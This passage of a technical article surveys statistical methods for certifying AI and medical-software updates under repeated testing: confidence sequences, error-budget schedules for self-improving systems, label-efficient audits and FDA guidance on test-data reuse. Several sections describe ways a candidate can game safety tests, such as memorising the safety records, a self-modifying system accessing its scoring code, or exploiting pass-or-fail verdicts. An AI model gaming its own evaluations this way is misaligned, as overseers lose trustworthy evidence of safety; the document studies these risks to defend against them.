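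The developer has to choose among these methods in advance. If a candidate fails the normal mixture with 70 harmful records and the developer then switches to the mixed bet, the developer is running two tests, each with its own 5% chance of error.

### Asymptotic confidence sequences

Many harm measures have no known upper limit, and some estimates, such as the effect of a medical treatment inferred from hospital records, do not allow exact confidence bounds. When statisticians analyze such data only once, they rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many records are approximately normally distributed. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) extends this approach to repeated analyses.

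As data accumulate, the ratio between the margin of an asymptotic confidence sequence and that of some exact confidence sequence approaches one. To prove this, Waudby-Smith and colleagues use a theorem that approximates the whole path of the running average by a path of normal variables. The central limit theorem is too weak because it describes only one sample size at a time. The formula is again a normal mixture, but it uses a standard deviation estimated from the data instead of the worst case. The method requires slightly more than a finite variance.

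In the running example, the estimated standard deviation for a harm rate of 7% is 0.255, about half the worst-case value of 0.5, so the margin at 1,000 records falls from 4.4 to 2.2 percentage points. The candidate with 70 harmful records therefore gets an upper bound of 9.2% and passes.

The guarantee holds only in the limit, however, and early looks can be badly misleading. If the first 20 records contain no harm, the estimated standard deviation and the margin are both zero, and a naive developer would release the candidate at once. A candidate with a true harm rate of 10% has a 12% chance of starting this way. Users of these sequences therefore need a minimum sample before the first look, and rarer harms require a larger minimum. Thomas and colleagues would call an algorithm built on an asymptotic sequence quasi-Seldonian.

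### Confidence horizons: fixing a last look

A confidence sequence allocates part of its permitted error to sample sizes that will never be reached. A hospital that can review at most 2,000 cases gains nothing from a guarantee at two million. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) instead limits the guarantee to a range of sample sizes, from m to Δm, both chosen in advance. Analysts can check the results at any time within that range, but the guarantee does not extend beyond it. Setting Δ to 1 gives the ordinary large-sample interval, and an infinite Δ corresponds to an asymptotic confidence sequence.

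The user also chooses how the interval narrows within the window. One version keeps the margin at the same number of standard errors throughout. Another is wider at first and narrower at the end, and its one-sided margin after t records is

x × (estimated standard deviation) × √m / t.

The value x is the level that a continuous random walk starting from zero at time 0 stays below, with probability 1 − δ, at all times from 1 to Δ. Mathis and Waudby-Smith derive a formula for this probability that needs only standard normal calculations.

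Suppose the developer in the running example plans to look at any time between 1,000 and 2,000 records. With Δ = 2, x is about 2.76. For an observed harm rate of 7%, the margin at 1,000 records is 2.2 points, the same as for the asymptotic confidence sequence. At 2,000 records it is 1.1 points, which is below the asymptotic sequence's 1.6 and close to the 0.9 for a single planned look under the normal approximation.

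Medical statisticians have long used similar designs for clinical trials, with a few interim analyses at fixed points. The two versions described above are continuous forms of the best-known designs, which Pocock proposed in 1977 and O'Brien and Fleming in 1979. With a horizon, testers can look after every record in the window. In the simulations, this detected real effects with fewer records on average, but the older designs were somewhat more likely to detect an effect by the end.

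Mathis and Waudby-Smith compared the methods on simulated data, with a first look at 1,000 records and windows ending at 1,500, 2,000 or 3,000. The horizons were narrower than both kinds of confidence sequence, and their total error at the end of the window matched the target. In another simulation, an experimenter compared six treatments on up to 1,500 subjects. After about 800 subjects, the horizon showed that the best treatment beat the runner-up, which the asymptotic confidence sequence never showed.

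These results also depend on the normal approximation. For skewed data, the error rate came close to its target once the first look included about 100 records, and in the six-treatment experiment the coverage of some intervals fell slightly below 95%. Harm data are often very skewed. In 1,000 records, a borderline candidate would produce about 100 harmful ones at a 10% limit but only about one at a limit of one in a thousand, where the approximation would be poor. The developer also has to stop at the horizon. If the candidate fails at the last look, the guarantee does not cover looks at further records, and another test would need its own share of the permitted error.

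### What has to stay fixed

All these methods bound a quantity that does not depend on the records used to bound it. The betting-game argument requires an unsafe candidate to have at least a 10% chance of causing harm on each new record, whatever the earlier records showed. This is true for a candidate fixed before the data arrive, but not for one chosen using those data.

The argument fails for the candidate that has memorised all 1,000 safety records. It behaves harmlessly on every record, so the bettor who guessed 7% multiplies the stake by 0.93/0.90 a thousand times and ends with more than 100 trillion. Under Ville's inequality, an unsafe candidate would reach 20 at most 5% of the time, but this one is certain to pass. The inequality does not apply because the candidate's behaviour on each record was already settled when the bettor placed the stake, so the bets were no longer fair.

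A confidence sequence therefore lets a tester look at the results for one candidate any number of times. If the tester uses the old records to choose a new candidate, however, its results on those records cannot count as evidence for it. The tester has to start the new candidate's wealth at 1 and bet only on fresh data. An e-process can also carry evidence across a series of candidates, provided that the tester uses each record to test only a candidate that was already fixed when the record was drawn.

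*Universal Inference* illustrates the same rule for a single test. Wasserman and colleagues split the data, use one half to estimate the most plausible alternative to the hypothesis, and compute the likelihood ratio on the other half. Given the first half, the estimate is fixed, so the expected ratio under the hypothesis is at most 1. If the same records were used for both the estimate and the ratio, the expected ratio could exceed 1.

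Howard and colleagues allow the quantity to change over time. Their general result covers the running average of each record's expected value, given everything that came before it. So a developer could update a system continually, score each version on the next record, and still have a valid confidence sequence. But the sequence would bound the average harm of all the versions so far, and the latest version could be much worse than that average.

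The order of the records must also be fixed in advance, because a developer who could reshuffle them until a candidate passed would be making many attempts on the same data. Usama and Qadir ran their sequential tests on stored data in one random order chosen in advance, and they issued certificates based only on that order. They also tried 20 other random orders to see how much the result varied. One diagnostic model passed on the official order but on only one of the 20 others.

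Several candidates can share one stream of records if the developer fixes all of them beforehand and divides the permitted error among them. Usama and Qadir do this with four versions of each update, testing each at δ/4. If a certificate decides which model the developer trains next, every later model depends on the audit data. Usama and Qadir then require either fresh data at every step or a much stricter test that covers every possible sequence of promotion decisions. For the stricter test, with K candidates at each step and the option of keeping the old model, the developer must divide the error permitted at step t by (K + 1)^t. With four candidates, the divisor is 5 at the first step, 25 at the second and 125 at the third.

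## Testing each new candidate on fresh data under one error budget

In *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025, revised 2026), Wu, Yin and colleagues propose a procedure for self-modifying systems that tests each new candidate on fresh data and gives one guarantee for the whole series of candidates. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003), which describes a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a neural network whose quality can be measured only with noisy tests, so Wu and colleagues require statistical evidence instead and accept a small probability of error.

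Their tests check whether a candidate is better than the incumbent, the version now in use. In the running example, the test checks whether harm lies below 10%. The same argument applies to both if a "bad" candidate is one that is no better than the incumbent in the first case and one that is unsafe in the second.

### The protocol

Each attempt has five steps:

1. The learner looks for a candidate, using development data and anything learned from earlier attempts.
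2. The tester freezes the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. The tester numbers the attempt k and reserves a share α_k of the error budget for it before seeing any results.
4. The tester draws fresh records and runs both versions on each one. An e-process accumulates the differences in score. If it reaches 1/α_k, the candidate becomes the new incumbent.
5. The tester records the outcome and the share spent, even if the attempt failed or broke off early.

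Suppose each answer is either right or wrong, and the bettor always stakes half their wealth on the candidate. The wealth grows by half when only the candidate is right, falls by half when only the incumbent is right, and otherwise stays the same. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the wealth does not grow on average. With α_1 at 2.5%, the candidate passes when the wealth reaches 40, which takes at least ten questions that only the candidate gets right.

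Failed attempts must count as tests, because otherwise a developer could restart the numbering after each failure and run any number of tests with the larger error allowance meant for the first. The candidate must also have no access to the scoring code, the test records or the budget log, because a self-modifying system could use it to make its own test easier to pass.

### Why the budget covers the whole run

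The theorem of Wu and colleagues has two conditions:

- Whatever happened before attempt k, a bad candidate passes that attempt with probability at most α_k. This is conditional validity.
- The shares α_1, α_2, α_3 and so on add up to at most δ in every possible run.

Under these conditions, the family-wise error is at most δ, however many attempts there are.

To prove this, consider everything known just before attempt k. The candidate is already fixed, so it is either bad or not, even though nobody knows which. If it is bad, it passes with probability at most α_k. If it is not, no error can occur. Averaging over all possible histories gives

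Pr(candidate k is bad and passes) ≤ E[α_k].

By the union bound, the probability of at least one such error is at most the sum of these terms:

Pr(any bad candidate passes) ≤ E[α_1 + α_2 + …] ≤ δ.

The learner may study every record from a failed test, because the next test uses new records. Daedalus lacks this protection because it keeps its old test data after a failure.

### Schedules for spending the budget

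Statisticians call this kind of division alpha-spending. *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics* (2024) describes it as an online version of the weighted Bonferroni correction and notes that it works regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

The plain Bonferroni correction splits the error budget δ equally, giving each of K attempts δ/K, but the developer must choose K in advance. Two other schedules allow any number of attempts by giving later ones smaller shares. The first gives attempt k a share of δ/(k(k+1)). These shares add up to δ because 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so all terms but the first cancel. The second gives attempt k a share of 6δ/(π²k²), and these shares also add up to δ because the sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6.

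The table applies them to the running example, with δ at 5% and 1,000 fresh records per attempt. Each cell gives the error allowed for that attempt and the largest number of harmful records a candidate can have and still pass under Hoeffding's bound.

| Schedule | Attempt 1 | Attempt 10 | Attempt 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ/10 | 0.5%; 48 | 0.5%; 48 | no test left |
| δ/100 | 0.05%; 38 | 0.05%; 38 | 0.05%; 38 |
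| δ/(k(k+1)) | 2.5%; 57 | 0.045%; 37 | 0.0005%; 21 |
| 6δ/(π²k²) | 3.0%; 58 | 0.030%; 36 | 0.0003%; 20 |

The two schedules that allow unlimited attempts hardly differ. Compared with an equal split over 100 attempts, δ/(k(k+1)) gives more of the error budget to each of the first nine attempts and less to each attempt from the tenth on. It suits a developer who expects to succeed early but cannot rule out needing many attempts. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) mentions shares proportional to 1/k^1.6, which decline more slowly and would give attempt 100 nearly three times as much as δ/(k(k+1)) does. But it also notes that any such schedule leaves later tests with low power, meaning little chance of passing a good candidate.

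*The Online Closure Principle* (2022) describes a refinement that is never worse than plain alpha-spending. When a candidate passes, the share of the error budget spent on its test can be used again. If the candidate was good, the test made no error, and if it was bad, the run already contains an error and later errors do not add to the family-wise count. If every candidate passes, each test can use the full 5%. However, a developer who keeps retrying without a pass recovers none of the budget.

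### Simulations and a training run

Wu and colleagues first tried the protocol on a problem for which they could compute the true effect of every change. The learner had to choose among seven interval counts for Simpson's rule, which estimates the area under a curve by dividing it into intervals. The score was the percentage of 36 test integrals solved within a set tolerance. They did 2,000 runs for each of two tolerances, each with 40 proposed changes.

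A change first had to look better in a screening on eight randomly drawn integrals. One of four policies then adopted it immediately, and another rejected every change. The other two required an e-process test on up to 1,024 further draws, one at 5% per attempt and the other under the schedule δ/(k(k+1)).

| Tolerance | Policy | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
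|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 0.001 | 5% per attempt | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | Shared budget | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| 0.001 | Reject all | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 60.96% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | 5% per attempt | 0% | 60.96% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | Shared budget | 0% | 60.96% | 1,021 |
| 0.0001 | Reject all | 0% | 33.33% | 0 |

At the looser tolerance, confirming candidates on more data prevented many mistakes, and every failed run under screening alone included a change that did real damage. But the results don't show that the shared error budget helped, because testing each attempt at 5% also produced no errors and used less data. At the stricter tolerance, the brief screening alone led to no mistakes.

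A second simulation, which included many changes with no effect, did show a difference between the two approaches. With a 5% error budget for each attempt, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs adopted at least one non-improving change, compared with 0.15% to 0.2% under the shared budget. Nearly all of the difference came from changes with no effect. But the shared budget accepted fewer useful changes. When the larger improvements were worth 0.25 points, it accepted 5.0 per run instead of 5.4, and when they were worth 0.10, it accepted 0.3 instead of 1.3.

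Wu and colleagues then calculated how quickly power declines over successive attempts for a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. Their test would accept it 24% of the time at attempt 1, 15% at attempt 2, 5% at attempt 10 and 1% at attempt 40. With the same error budget and data, no valid test could accept it more than 15% of the time at attempt 10 or 4% at attempt 40.

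The training run used ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. In each of two rounds, the team trained three copies of an image classifier at different learning rates and submitted the best. Each test compared the candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws, using an exact binomial test at a fixed sample size instead of an e-process. In round 1, the candidate alone was right on 3,941 draws and the incumbent alone on 954, so the candidate passed. In round 2, the counts were 401 and 405, so the candidate failed, although it had scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent on the development data. On 12,804 separate images, the accepted update raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, while the rejected one would have added 0.04 points.

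Two attempts are too few to show whether the error rate holds over a long run, and a plain 5% test would have led to the same decisions. The draws came from one fixed pool of 49,968 images, so the guarantee covers accuracy on that pool, not on new photographs. Wu and colleagues no longer count some of their earlier positive results as certified improvements, because the published bounds did not support them. Those results came from another image dataset and a lunar-landing game.

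### Limiting the share of bad updates

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, pursue a weaker goal than family-wise control. Their method, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected value of

(number of bad updates accepted) / (number of updates accepted),

counted as zero if nothing passes. An update is bad here if it lowers the true score by at least a tolerance ε, which was 10 percentage points in the experiments. The user sets a limit q on the rate, which was 30%.

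TRUST relaxes its tests as it accepts more updates. If an attempt uses 1 percentage point of the error budget, the test runs at a level of 1% before any update is accepted and at 5% after four acceptances. The level can rise because a bad update accepted after four others makes up at most one fifth of the final number of accepted updates. With R earlier acceptances and a test level of α, a bad update therefore adds at most α/(R + 1) to the expected share of bad updates among those accepted. TRUST deducts exactly that amount from the budget, and the deductions never total more than q. A language model chooses how much of the budget to use on each candidate, but poor choices cannot break the guarantee because TRUST fixes the level before the test.

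If every candidate is bad, the first acceptance makes the share of accepted updates that are bad 100%, so TRUST limits the probability of any acceptance to q, as a family-wise rule would. The two rules differ when many good updates pass. One bad update among 20 accepted is a share of 5%, which a team may tolerate for prompts it can easily replace.

TRUST also reuses its test records and tries to correct for this. It draws tasks at random from a fixed pool, returns them after each round, and tracks which ones it has used. Before each draw, it calculates the probability ζ that the next task has been used before. It then raises the threshold that a score must reach to count as evidence for the candidate, by an amount proportional to ζ. At the default setting, the threshold is 10 points below the incumbent's score when none of the remaining tasks have been used, and 8 points below when all of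 them have.

The correction is valid only if a bad candidate's expected score, after inflation from reuse, is still at or below this raised threshold. A candidate that has memorised the pool would violate this assumption. Gao and colleagues offer no way to estimate the right correction from data, so the user has to guess how strong the adaptive dependence is.

The team compared several acceptance rules on three benchmarks with two language models, using five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings. One was a greedy rule that accepts any update that scores higher. On average, 45.6% of the updates it accepted brought no improvement on separate test questions, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. The average final gain was 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the greedy rule, though the greedy rule did better in two of the six settings.

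Of two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, one never accepted an update and the other accepted only three across all its runs. A likely reason is the small pool of 200 validation tasks. Even if the first attempt used all 200 at an error level of 2.5%, Hoeffding's margin for a difference between two scores would be 19 points. TRUST also had an easier task, since it may accept slight losses while the Gödel machine requires proof of a gain. Slight losses can add up, since TRUST could accept ten updates that each lower the score by 5 points.

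### Labelling only disagreements

Getting expert judgements about fresh inputs often costs far more than collecting the inputs. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses the fact that an update cannot change the error rate on inputs where the old and new models give the same answer. If they disagree on 2% of inputs, the new model's error rate can be at most 2 percentage points higher than the old model's, whatever the correct answers are.

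The procedure, DISCERN, first runs both models on unlabelled inputs and computes a confidence sequence for the disagreement rate. If the upper bound falls below the permitted loss, DISCERN certifies the update without any labels. Otherwise, it sends a random sample of the disagreements to human reviewers. It weights each label by the inverse of its probability of selection and updates a second confidence sequence for the difference in error rates. A separate model may choose which disagreements are most worth labelling. Poor choices waste labels, but the guarantee still holds as long as every disagreement has some minimum chance of selection.

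Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed grows roughly as ρ²/ε², where ρ is the rate at which the models disagree and ε is the permitted loss. A tester who cannot see where the models disagree needs about ρ/ε² labels, which is ten times as many when ρ is 10%.

In the experiments, the permitted loss was 1 point and most of the models were simple classifiers. Of 1,672 audits of acceptable updates, 56% needed no labels. For the 163 audits where the models disagreed more often, the median was 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when reviewers labelled every input. Many of the updates were routine, such as retraining with a new random seed, and barely changed the model's answers. A developer responding to an NSF has to change more, because a candidate must behave differently in more than 2% of cases to reduce harm from 12% to below 10%.

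The guarantee requires that equal answers have equal losses, so it does not cover open-ended text scored by a judge. The certificate rules out only a loss larger than the tolerance, so it is useful for safety only if the incumbent is already safe by a sufficient margin.

For a series of updates, DISCERN tests each one on fresh inputs and divides one error budget among them, for example by giving the kth update a share proportional to 1/k². Balachandran adds that audits may share inputs because the union bound does not require the audits to be independent. This is true only if each audit is valid on its own, which can fail if a developer has used the shared inputs to choose the next candidate.

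Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, also use an AI judge's predictions in the estimate itself, with human labels correcting the judge's errors. They show that labelling the cases where the judge is unsure, which is the usual advice, can backfire in a betting test. If the judge is 99% sure that an update improved an answer, the tester will rarely check that case, so a contrary label would carry a very large weight. The tester must keep every bet small to survive such a label, even if one never appears. Their method, SOLD, sets a minimum labelling rate for each case according to how badly the judge's prediction could turn out. It needed fewer labels than the alternatives in simulations and on two question-answering datasets.

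### Biased scoring and accumulated losses

An error budget accounts for sampling error but not for a biased scorer. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds a second fresh sample for each candidate, called the calibration sample, and rates the results with both the everyday scorer and a more trusted reference procedure. The test then subtracts an upper bound on the scorer's bias from the measured gain. In simulations with a scorer that was too generous by 0.25, the uncorrected rule accepted a harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while the corrected rule never did. When Lonkar deliberately drew the calibration sample from cases where the scorer was much less biased, the corrected rule accepted a harmful update in every run.

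To limit accumulated losses, Lonkar compares each candidate's important abilities with those of a fixed reference version instead of the latest incumbent. Each replacement of the reference requires its own test and share of the error budget. The total permitted loss is the sum of the stated tolerances, so a tolerance of 2 points for each of five replacements and 2 for the current version permits a total loss of 12 points.

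The calibration makes testing require much more data. In Lonkar's planning example, with three measures and a candidate that clears each threshold by 10 points, attempt 1 needs about 85,000 observations per measure, attempt 10 needs 158,000, and attempt 100 needs 232,000. These figures come from conservative bounds, and Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent.

### What fresh records cost

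Each new attempt faces a stricter test, but the data needed to pass grows slowly with the number of attempts. In the betting example, the schedule δ/(k(k+1)) raises the required wealth from 40 at attempt 1 to 202,000 at attempt 100. Because each win multiplies wealth, the smallest number of wins needed rises only from 10 to 31.

The larger drawback is that every attempt needs a new set of records. Under Hoeffding's bound, a candidate with an observed harm rate of 7% needs about 2,050 fresh records to pass at attempt 1, 4,280 at attempt 10 and 6,790 at attempt 100. Collecting enough for such a candidate every time would take about 35,000 records over ten attempts and 573,000 over a hundred. Splitting the error budget equally over a hundred planned attempts would reduce the hundred-attempt total to 422,000.

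If the sample size does not grow, new candidates may eventually stop passing. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, show for one standard model that alpha-spending allows only a finite expected number of passes, even in an endless series of tests. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result when each attempt has a limited amount of evidence. Neither result gives a useful estimate of when the last pass will come. A developer can avoid the problem by collecting more data for later attempts.

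Many developers cannot get new records that often. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, decides against using fresh data in every round because self-improving agents rarely have newly labelled cases. Computing time can also be an obstacle. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, used the Gödel machine's spending rule to build a test for changes to an agent's tools and prompts, with NSF as the safe outcome. But Sengupta left the test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

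Whether to collect fresh records for each candidate depends on what the developer wants to learn from a failure. If the error budget is split equally across ten attempts, each candidate can pass with up to 48 harmful records, whether the developer uses ten separate sets of 1,000 records or reuses one set and sees only whether each candidate passed. The other 9,000 records therefore don't make the test easier to pass, but they let the developer examine every harmful case after a failure, find out what went wrong, and train the next candidate on the old test records.

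## Approving updates to medical software with pass-or-fail answers

Software that helps doctors read scans or monitor patients can improve when its makers retrain it on new cases. Each new version needs testing on patient records with reliable labels, which may require several specialists to examine every case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, which describes a research programme, acknowledges that manufacturers want to reuse their test data because good data sets are hard to collect, but warns that repeated use can make a model look better than it is.

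Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco, worked on this problem with four FDA researchers and an anaesthesiologist. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, they test a series of candidate updates on the same records and tell the developer only whether each one passed. The FDA helped fund the work and lists it as a resource, but the paper is not official policy.

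### FDA's advice on reusing test data

FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) is guidance for software that marks possible abnormalities on scans. In it, FDA discourages repeated use of test data and encourages manufacturers to collect new, independent cases for each new or modified algorithm. A manufacturer that still wants to reuse cases should show that this does not bias the results unreasonably. FDA recommends several controls:

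- Draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time.
- Retire cases that no longer represent current practice.
- Set a small, fixed limit on how often each case may be used.
- Keep the developers behind a "firewall", so that they see only summary results.
- Log every use of the data, including tests whose results never reach FDA.

Manufacturers should also report results separately for old and new test cases. This would expose the harmful candidate in the earlier example of pooled data.

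The controls make it harder to tune an algorithm to the test data, but they don't quantify the remaining risk. Summary results may also include exact scores. In the running example, exact scores revealed so much that the union bound was useless by the fourth attempt.

Manufacturers can also agree on updates with FDA in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the manufacturer describes the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again each time. The current version (2025) has the same three parts and, like the advice on scans, is not legally binding.

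In the 2024 text, FDA asks manufacturers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about the data and the results. If an update fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update. But the manufacturer may test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Statistically, the repeat test counts as another attempt. If the investigators show the developers individual test cases, the developers also learn far more than they would from a pass-or-fail answer.

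FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that completing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

### The tree of decision histories

Suppose the tester reports only "pass" or "fail". Before the first test the developer knows nothing about the safety data, so there is only one possible first candidate. As in the worst case for Daedalus2, the number of possible candidates then doubles every round, because each verdict can lead to a different next one. Over T rounds, the number of possible tests is

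1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1.

These candidates form a tree that branches after each test. The safety data determine which path the developer takes through the tree, but not which candidate is at each branching point. Adaptive dependence can therefore be handled by counting the tests in the tree.

The developer does not have to draw the tree or even have a plan, as long as there is some candidate they would submit after each sequence of answers, such as two failures and a pass. That choice may depend on new training data, a coin toss or a colleague's suggestion, provided none of these carries information about the safety data. The tree is fixed once these outside influences are fixed, and a guarantee that holds for every possible tree also holds on average over the influences.

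Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each candidate in the tree separately, and the union bound covers them all, including those the developer never submits. If the tester runs every test at δ/(2^T − 1), the family-wise error is therefore at most δ. The margin is

√[(ln(2^T − 1) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

With ten rounds, 1,000 safety records and δ at 5%, there are 1,023 possible tests, each run at an error level of about 0.005%. The margin is 7.0 percentage points, so a candidate can pass with at most 29 harmful records, compared with 61 if there were only a single test.

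The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of rounds, but the number of records needed for a given margin grows only roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of tests, so each additional round adds about 0.69 to the sum inside the square root. A candidate with an observed harm rate of 7% would pass with about 5,500 records, which could be reused for all ten rounds. Using a fresh set for each round, with the error budget split equally, would require about 29,000 records in total.

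### Stopping at the first pass

A developer needs the full tree if they continue to submit updates after one has passed, as a maker of medical software normally would. An algorithm that returns NSF and tries again usually stops as soon as a candidate passes, in which case it needs a much smaller correction.

Such a learner makes each attempt only after all earlier ones have failed. Its candidates therefore form a fixed list, c_1, c_2, …, c_K, and the safety data determine only how far it gets through that list.

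If the tester runs the test of c_k at level δ_k, the union bound gives

Pr(the learner releases an unsafe candidate) ≤ δ_1 + δ_2 + … + δ_K.

Setting each δ_k to δ/K keeps the total at δ, so K attempts need a correction for K tests. Ten attempts therefore have the same margin (0.051) and the same limit (48 harmful records) as ten tests of candidates chosen in advance.

The table compares the two situations for the running example. Margins are in percentage points, and each limit is the largest number of harmful records a candidate can have and still pass.

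| Rounds | Possible tests, stopping at first pass | Margin | Limit | Possible tests, full tree | Margin | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.9 | 61 | 1 | 3.9 | 61 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 52 | 31 | 5.7 | 43 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.1 | 48 | 1,023 | 7.0 | 29 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.5 | 45 | about 1 million | 9.2 | 8 |
| 25 | 25 | 5.6 | 44 | about 34 million | 10.1 | none can pass |

In an intermediate case, a developer stops at the second pass. The history before each round then contains at most one pass, which can have come at any earlier round. Ten rounds then give 55 possible tests and a limit of 40 harmful records.

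### What the developer must not learn

These counts hold only if the developer learns nothing about the safety data except the verdicts. If a tester also tells a developer who stops at the first pass whether each failure was narrow or clear, there are two kinds of failure, and the number of possible histories doubles at every round. Ten attempts again give 1,023 possible tests, and the limit drops from 48 harmful records to 29. If the developer also continues after a pass, there are three possible results per round and 29,524 possible tests.

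Information can also leak in less obvious ways. A tester might mention that a model did badly on elderly patients, or a developer might train on other scans from patients in the safety set. The count doesn't cover these cases, but it does apply to any learner that receives only verdicts, including a self-improving agent tested repeatedly on the same benchmark.

A pass-or-fail answer can still give the developer a useful number. If the tester asks whether harm is below 8% instead of 10%, a pass gives an upper bound of 8%. Each question is another test and has to be included in the tree. Feng and colleagues use this approach in their experiments, where the improvement a candidate must show rises with every approval.

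The tester may add fresh records between rounds, because the candidates still depend on the old records only through the verdicts. Fresh records help because a fixed safety set gradually stops resembling current patients, and correcting for the number of tests cannot fix that.

### Recycling the error budget

Dividing the error budget equally among all 1,023 tests wastes most of it on candidates that the developer will never submit, and a candidate's share is not reused when it passes. Feng and colleagues instead give each test in the tree a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and run each test at a significance level equal to its weight times the error budget. When a candidate passes, its weight moves to the candidates that could follow it, which statisticians call alpha-recycling.

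The developer chooses where the weight goes. At one extreme, a developer who expects every update to pass can give all the weight to the first candidate and, after each pass, move it all to the next one. In the running example, every candidate could then have up to 61 harmful records, as in a single test, but the first failure would end the testing because no weight would be left.

A more cautious developer could start with the ten equal shares of 0.5% used for stopping at the first pass. If the third candidate passes, its share becomes available for later candidates. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues move 80% of a passed candidate's weight to the next candidate, 80% of the rest to the one after that, and so on. Under this rule, the next candidate could have up to 47 harmful records. If it failed, the following one could have up to 40, and after another failure the limit would be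 33. All three limits are more lenient than the 29 allowed when the full tree is divided equally.

Recycling does not increase the total risk, for much the same reason that a tester with fresh data can reuse the share of a successful test. Until the first error, weight is recycled only from safe candidates. Even if every safe candidate's weight were recycled, the weights of the unsafe candidates would add up to at most 1, so the union bound still limits the probability of any error to δ.

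### Taking account of similar candidates

Successive versions of a model usually share most of their training data and make similar predictions. The union bound doesn't account for this similarity and adds up their error probabilities as if their lucky results never overlapped. Correcting for the overlap is hard in a tree, because the calculation would normally require every candidate, including those on branches not taken, which nobody has built. Feng and colleagues propose two methods that don't require the unbuilt candidates.

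The fixed-sequence method treats each run of failures after a pass as a group. The developer has built every candidate in the current run, so the tester can measure how closely their results on the safety data agree. The tester then sets the level of each new test so that the following probability matches its share of the error budget:

Pr(all earlier candidates in the run fail, and this one passes), if all of them are unsafe.

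Suppose two candidates each have a share of 2.5%. If their results are independent, the second test can run at 2.56%, only slightly above its share. If the candidates are identical, it can run at 5%, because any lucky result that would have passed the first test has already been counted. In the running example, testing at 5% would raise the second candidate's limit from 57 harmful records to 61. Real candidates fall between these extremes. The method also helps a learner that stops at its first pass and so never uses recycling.

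The other method uses hypothetical updates. Before testing begins, the developer writes down an exact procedure for updating the model, including which training data to use and how to choose the settings. The procedure can't use any feedback from the safety data. The tester runs the resulting models on the safety data but reveals nothing about their results and never approves them for use. These models serve only as a reference for judging the candidates that the developer submits.

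Part of the error budget covers the chance that the safety data give a misleading result for one of these hypothetical models. If a real candidate closely resembles its hypothetical counterpart, a result that is misleading for one will usually be misleading for both, so this part of the budget already covers most of the risk. T rounds need only T hypothetical models, so the correction for a developer who keeps close to the plan is nearer to one for T tests than to one for 2^T − 1. The guarantee still holds if the developer departs from the plan, but this advantage is lost.

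An FDA change control plan already includes much of the information required for the method, since the manufacturer must describe how and when it will retrain the model. But the plan would have to be more exact, because it must fully determine the hypothetical models, with no decisions left to make later.

Both methods depend on estimating how the candidates' results vary together. Feng and colleagues use a normal approximation for this, so the guarantee is less exact than one from Hoeffding's bound combined with a simple count. Recycling alone does not need the approximation.

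### The simulations

Feng and colleagues allowed a family-wise error rate of 10% in their experiments, instead of the 5% used in the running example. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

The first simulation tested whether a developer could exploit pass-or-fail answers. The safety set had only 100 records, and the starting model was the best possible, so all 50 proposed updates were unacceptable. The developer changed the model's weight on one irrelevant variable at a time, in one direction and then the other. Whenever a change passed, the developer moved that weight further in the same direction.

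The team repeated the simulation 400 times. When each test used a 10% error level with no correction, 75% of the runs approved at least one bad update. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Withholding the scores did not prevent overfitting. All the corrected methods kept the error at or below the intended 10%.

This result is not surprising for the plain correction. Fifty rounds give about 10^15 possible tests, and correcting for that many makes each test so strict that almost no update can pass with 100 records. The result is more informative about the methods that use similarity, because their tests are easier to pass and they rely on an approximation. But 400 runs can measure an error rate of 10% only to within about 3 percentage points either way, and the team tried only one way of exploiting the verdicts.

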